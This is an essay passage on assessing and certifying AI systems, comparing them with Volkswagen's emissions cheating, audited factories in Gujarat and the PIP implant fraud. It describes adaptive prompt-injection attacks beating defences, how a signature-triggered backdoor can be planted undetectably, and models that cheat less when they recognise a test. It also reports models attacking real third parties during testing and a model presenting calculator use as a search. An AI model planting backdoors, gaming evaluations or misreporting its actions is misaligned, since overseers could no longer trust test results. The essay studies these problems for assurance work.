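The defence lowered the adaptive attacker's success by 29 points, but a certificate based on the fixed attacks would have understated the risk more than fourfold. Hiding the model's replies from the attacker made little difference. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who saw the replies defeated the defence on 48, and one who never saw them did so on 41.

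Defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read, have fared similarly. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences with the best results on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. That figure is not an average over all attacks, because it comes from 40 cases that the researchers picked for their vulnerability. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes it a rule to test defences only against an adversary who knows them, with one stated exception.

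Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because its proof covers every change within a radius, but no such radius exists for the meaning of a sentence. Testers can measure how much effort it takes to break a system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found weaknesses in every system it tested, but its experts needed about 40 times as long to find them in one model as in another, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A certificate could state that a named team failed to break a system in a given number of hours, but it would not cover a better team, or the same team a year later with new tools.

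### Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest developer could train a model with a backdoor, so that a secret change to an input makes the model give whatever answer the developer wants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proves that such a backdoor may be impossible to detect by testing.

The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The developer takes an ordinary model and adds a step that looks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input. If the step finds one, the model gives the answer the developer chose; otherwise it answers as before. Finding an input on which the two versions differ would require forging a signature, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method can do this. At a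 common level of security, a random guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, so a laboratory running a million tests a second would need around 10²⁵ years.

As with the printed coat, a failure rate measured by random sampling would be correct but would not protect against the developer or anyone who bought the key.

Someone who could read the program would probably notice the added step. But for certain learning methods that start from randomly drawn features, the paper also constructs backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The developer follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. This result depends on further cryptographic assumptions and does not cover how companies train today's language models. It does rule out a general guarantee that an assessor with access to the weights will find every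 backdoor.

Wu and Hilton describe a related limit on searching for failures. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, even though it is easy to calculate how often that output should occur. They hope to use a network's internal values to estimate how often failures occur when searching can't find them.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In 2024, Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user who distrusts the model picks r at random, asks the model for its answers to x + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first. Both inputs look random, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. If the model is right on 99% of random inputs, each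 calculation is right at least 98% of the time for every x, and repeating it with new values of r makes an error very unlikely.

The method uses only the model's answers, which makes it attractive to outside assessors. But it works only when a known rule relates the correct answers to different questions. No such rule relates a photograph of a pedestrian to the same photograph with random numbers added, or one legal question to another.

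### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Carmakers have sold cars that behaved differently under test than on the road. American regulators used to measure exhaust fumes mainly in laboratories, where a car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. In a study published in 2014, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory exceeded it on the road, one emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

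In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 Volkswagen and Audi cars had software that detected the official emissions test. The software checked signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and switched on the full emission controls only when these matched the test. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

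Repeating the laboratory test would have made the measurement more precise, but no closer to the car's emissions on the road. Within days, the agency told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet. The European Union was already preparing road tests with portable instruments, which became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. Each test drive includes town, country and motorway sections. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in these tests. The rules also define which temperatures and altitudes count, so a manufacturer could still tune a car to run cleanly only within those ranges.

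### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that lowered a car's emissions when it detected a test. A language model can learn in training to behave differently when it is being tested, without anybody intending it, and nobody can find what triggers the change by reading the model's weights.

Models can tell many tests from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The tests that companies rely on can be easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 classified its own transcripts. It labelled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each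 group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

The rate at which Chinese models recognize safety tests rose from near zero to close to that of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

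Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is less evidence on whether it does. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task that a model could complete by cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one artificial task, picked because it seemed the most telling, and peralice calls the result tentative. If the result held more widely, a model that cheats on 34% of real tasks would cheat about 7% of the time on a test that it recognised 99% of the time.

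*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge with access to the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had influenced a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema points out, so an assessor cannot correct the test results for it.

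A model may also mistake reality for a test. During AISI's safety testing last summer, models took 19 actions against real third parties, such as trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. They did not yet know to what extent the agent had treated the situation as fictional.

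### Sampling from real use

One possible remedy, suggested by the road test for cars, is to make the test as similar as possible to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a random user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they run the same checks on real traffic to see how well the test predicted the new model's behaviour.

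The simulation addresses several of these problems. Its prompts match real use in frequency and wording, and GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of that in real conversations. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

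For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. The largest error was for replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, which engineers can reduce.

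Agents are harder to simulate, because their actions change files and databases that a tester cannot safely let them touch. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agents' tools. When the imitating model could draw on the original code and past responses, a model asked to pick out the real transcript did no better than chance.

Outside assessors usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were still accurate enough to find common kinds of misbehaviour, but they may be less accurate for agents, which people hardly used at the time.

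Sampling from real use does not account for attackers who adapt to the new model or a developer who holds the key to a backdoor. It can also miss rare failures and uses that only become possible with the new model. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately picking conversations that are more likely to go wrong, a form of importance sampling, but testers would have to know roughly which ones those are, as with the cut-ins.

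## How reliable third-party assessors are

The calculations so far assume that the assessor reports what the test found. An assessor who leaves five missed scratches out of the report, or lets the maker pick the sample, can make a bad system pass. Assessors have a motive to do this when makers choose and pay them, because a strict assessor may lose the next contract to a lenient one. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution auditors in India.

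### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat, India, that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement.

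The existing system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed suitable degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the figures.

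The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. The table compares the two.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random |
| Source of the fee | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings |
| False reports of compliance | 29% of readings | About 6% of readings |

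In a back-check, staff from an engineering college arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. An auditor who falsified ten readings had only about an 11% chance of none being checked. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

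The researchers measured false reporting under the usual system by making similar checks at those factories without warning the auditors. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, perhaps because much lower readings would have attracted attention.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution when the pool paid than when the factory did. The new system therefore changed how firms reported, rather than merely attracting more honest ones. A licensing scheme that only tried to pick out trustworthy firms would not have addressed the effect of who pays.

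Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that emissions at factories under the new system averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately, because the regulator reserves those for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested the whole package, so it cannot show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without back-checks would leave auditors free to take side payments, and back-checks would be less effective if factories could still reward a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee did not cover the measurements. Under either system, about 30% of the factories submitted no report in a given year. The researchers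 also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

Chimney testing differs from machine learning testing mainly because two teams measuring the same chimney can expect similar readings, while two teams testing a chatbot may not agree on what counts as a failure. Back-checks should work well for products with a clear right answer, such as the scratch detector. Suppose an assessor reports no misses in 299 scratched parts, but the system actually misses 3% of scratches. A second laboratory that tests 100 fresh scratched parts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. One miss would not prove that the assessor lied, since a system that misses only 0.5% of scratches has about a 39% chance of missing at least one of the 100. Over many certificates, however, an honest assessor's results should match the back-checks on average. An authority could also look for results that cluster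 suspiciously close to the acceptance limit.

### The PIP breast implants

A maker can also deceive its assessor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which have been in the highest risk class under European rules since 2003. Its notified body, the organization that assessed its compliance with those rules, was the German company TÜV Rheinland. This is a separate company from TÜV AUSTRIA, which samples the finished product when it audits machine learning systems. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the implants' design in 2004. In March 2010, French health agency inspectors found that many implants contained a different gel from the approved one. PIP had been using industrial silicone since late 2002.

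According to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, PIP sold nearly a million of these implants, and TÜV checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed.

TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and before each one PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid all traces of the unapproved gel, according to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020). PIP also deleted its purchases of industrial silicone from the database, but it did not falsify its purchases of the approved gel. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), notes that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. The auditors inspected the purchasing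 department during these years and could have compared gel purchases with implant production, or asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

A few tests could have exposed this fraud, whereas rare failures can take thousands to find. If half of the implants on sale had contained the wrong gel, TÜV would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one by buying five at random from clinics and analysing them. The auditors missed the fraud because PIP chose what to show them.

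TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) defends the company by arguing that the rules required it to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products, and that PIP deceived it as well as the patients. French criminal courts recognised the company as a victim of the fraud. The defence is partly right about the law, but it also shows that a certificate based on procedures can provide little assurance when the maker is dishonest.

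### What the courts held

PIP went out of business, so many of the women sued the certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to do everything necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law.

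French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A court found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. The Cour de cassation then ordered a retrial in 2018. In a separate case, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found against the company in February 2021. The court's press statement, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), says it accepted claims from 13,456 women but rejected those of 6,205 others, whose documents did not show that they had received the certified model.

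In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. The missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. But the judges overturned the ruling on compensation because the appeal court had contradicted itself by holding TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. The case went to an appeal court in Lyon. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the Cour de cassation held again in two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect.

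German law led to a similar position on different grounds. A health insurer had sued PIP's certifier for about €50,000 to recover the cost of operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled that the women could not rely on the contract between PIP and the certifier, because PIP had signed it to gain access to the market, not to protect patients. However, it held that a notified body can be liable if it breaches the legislation on medical devices, because that legislation does aim to protect patients. The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the certifier had breached it.

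The European medical device regulation of 2017 now requires notified bodies to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. Five years is a long interval, but makers can no longer clean up before a visit because they don't know the date.

A software company can do what PIP did at almost no cost by giving the assessor one version of a model and selling another. The assessor can guard against this by testing the service unannounced through an ordinary customer account, much as NHTSA buys its test cars from dealerships.

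### Where AI rules require an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act has two main routes for systems it classes as high-risk. One covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need a third-party assessment under other European laws. The assessor, called a notified body, checks the AI requirements as part of the same procedure. A maker of a system like IDx-DR would therefore need an outside assessor in Europe.

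The other route covers a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. For most of these, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies, which is a first-party assessment in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do this only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or similar official specifications. Otherwise, they must involve a notified body.

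This division follows existing product law rather than the difficulty of the test. A system that rejects job applicants could harm thousands of people before anybody noticed a pattern, and its maker has as much reason to report a good result as a factory in Gujarat. But Europe has far too few qualified assessors to require an outside assessment of every such system.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. One reason was a delay in the harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones. Authorities presume that a system that follows these standards complies with the law. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had been due to finish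 them in 2025.

The Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but does not specify a number. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use. A notified body can check whether a stated figure is true, but the law sets no threshold for judging whether 95% is good enough. The harmonised standards could set limits for particular products, as FDA does for glucose monitors, though it would be hard for one standard to set a sensible limit for both exam marking and credit scoring.

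### Audits of frontier models

The most capable general-purpose models have no established third-party assessment scheme. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. They would also examine how the company uses models internally, because a model can do harm without going on sale. The new UN rules for automated vehicles similarly require auditors to examine a maker's safety management as well as its cars.

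The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels":

- At level 1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. The leading developers should reach this level soon.
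- Level 3 would take still less on trust, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
- Level 4, also out of reach today, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how well the model performs, so a thorough level 2 audit could conclude that a model fails often. Level 4 seems unattainable through testing alone, because a developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Auditors would also have to watch the training or have some other reason to trust it.

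Audits of such models also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change to the model, the software around it or users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire automatically when one no longer holds. Automated checks would cover what changes fast, while auditors would return for major releases and serious incidents.

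Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or insure against AI risks. They know the practical difficulties well, but such organisations may benefit if audits become compulsory.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily agreed with the White House to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring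 an auditor by signing a contract.

SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe how far they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire any. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could lead to a scheme for certifying or registering assessors.

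None of these laws, commitments or proposals sets a numerical limit on robustness. The minimum standards due in January could include numbers, but the six companies would then choose the limits for their own products. An auditor, like a notified body under the AI Act, could check a company's published failure rate but would have no limit to judge it by.

### Who should accredit and pay the assessors

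Accreditation is a formal check that an assessor is competent and independent. European authorities already vet notified bodies, and Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, together with an "auditor of auditors". They base this proposed body on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

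Sceptics can reply that vetting has a poor record. The regulator had certified the auditors in Gujarat, and TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated notified body throughout the PIP fraud. Vetting checks assessors' competence, but their incentives and the quality of their work also matter. A supervisor that repeated a fifth of assessors' tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would learn more than one that inspected their qualifications every two years.

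Makers can pay for assessment without choosing the assessor or negotiating the fee. They could pay a fixed charge into a central pool, which an authority would use to pay the assessors it assigns. This would still satisfy the usual argument for letting the maker pay, which is that it benefits from the certificate and taxpayers should not bear the cost. The six American companies are each to hire their own auditor, which is closer to the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The accounting and credit rating industries work similarly. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

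Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for frontier AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, so no single client mattered much. With six large developers and perhaps a handful of capable auditors, each auditor would expect to work for every developer eventually and might still want to seem agreeable. Developers could also reasonably object to an auditor with poor security or no experience of their systems. An authority could draw only from auditors that meet strict requirements, but this would leave even fewer auditors.

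Even without a large market, the authority could pay each auditor the same amount whatever the auditor finds, and have a second team repeat part of the work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. These measures are easier to introduce, but similar rules did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, where auditors already had to rotate.

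### Testing from outside or looking inside

A black-box assessor sees only a model's answers, so the company does not have to reveal any secrets. Those answers are enough for failure-free tests and for Levy and Perl's two-stage scheme.

The argument for deeper access is that some models recognise tests, and some methods for estimating rare failures require the model's weights. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to interview staff and to examine models' internals, the training process, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions.

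Companies worry that each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, and anyone who steals the weights has the whole product. According to the proposal, financial auditors and security testers already handle secrets under strict contracts. For example, only part of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, and only on the company's premises. An AI system could also analyse or summarise data that no outsider may read, but the auditors would then have to verify that it is reliable and that the company has not tampered with it.

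The PIP case supports both sides. Testing a few implants bought from clinics would probably have exposed the fraud. Comparing purchase records with production would probably have exposed it too, but the auditors did not do this, although they could see the records. Deeper access is therefore worth little if the auditor has no time or incentive to use it, and it can make an audit seem more thorough than it was.

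How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim. To certify that a scratch detector misses at most 1% of scratches, the assessor needs a random sample of parts and confirmation that the factory uses the tested version. For a chatbot, the assessor would also need a random sample of real conversations, which only the company has.

Developers largely decide the terms on which outsiders assess their models. When they give outsiders non-public access, they usually do so under individual contracts, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A published audit should at least state what the auditor asked to see and what the company refused.

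### Should a certificate protect a company from liability?

Some proposals would reward certified companies with legal protection. The original version of California's Senate Bill 813 (2025) would have let developers use certification by a private body as a defence against some claims for injury. Supporters argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward like this, and that a company that has met a demanding standard should be able to predict its legal risks.

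The main objection to full protection from liability is that a certified system can still fail. If a system may fail once in 1,000 uses and people use it ten million times a year, its certificate allows up to 10,000 failures a year. With full protection, the people harmed would bear the cost, and the company would have less reason to fix faults it discovers after the assessment. Protection also makes a lenient certificate more valuable, which strengthens the incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

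As a compromise, a court could treat the certificate as evidence that the company took care, but not as decisive evidence. The certificate would count only for the tested version, within its application domain, and only if the company had not withheld information from the assessor. Under this rule, Waymo could not have used its low injury rate to defend software that handled school buses incorrectly.

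Assessors may also need some legal protection, because small audit organisations might otherwise refuse risky work or be unable to insure it. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, but they want victims to still have someone to sue. If the protection were too generous, an assessor would have little to lose by approving a product without a proper check.

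An assessor held liable for a bad audit can owe large sums. In February 2023, a French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). At that average, compensating all 13,456 women whose claims the court had accepted would cost about €223 million. The threat of paying that much should make an assessor careful, but lawsuits correct bad audits slowly. French courts were still ruling on TÜV Rheinland's liability in 2024, fourteen years after inspectors discovered the fraud, whereas a typical back-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit.
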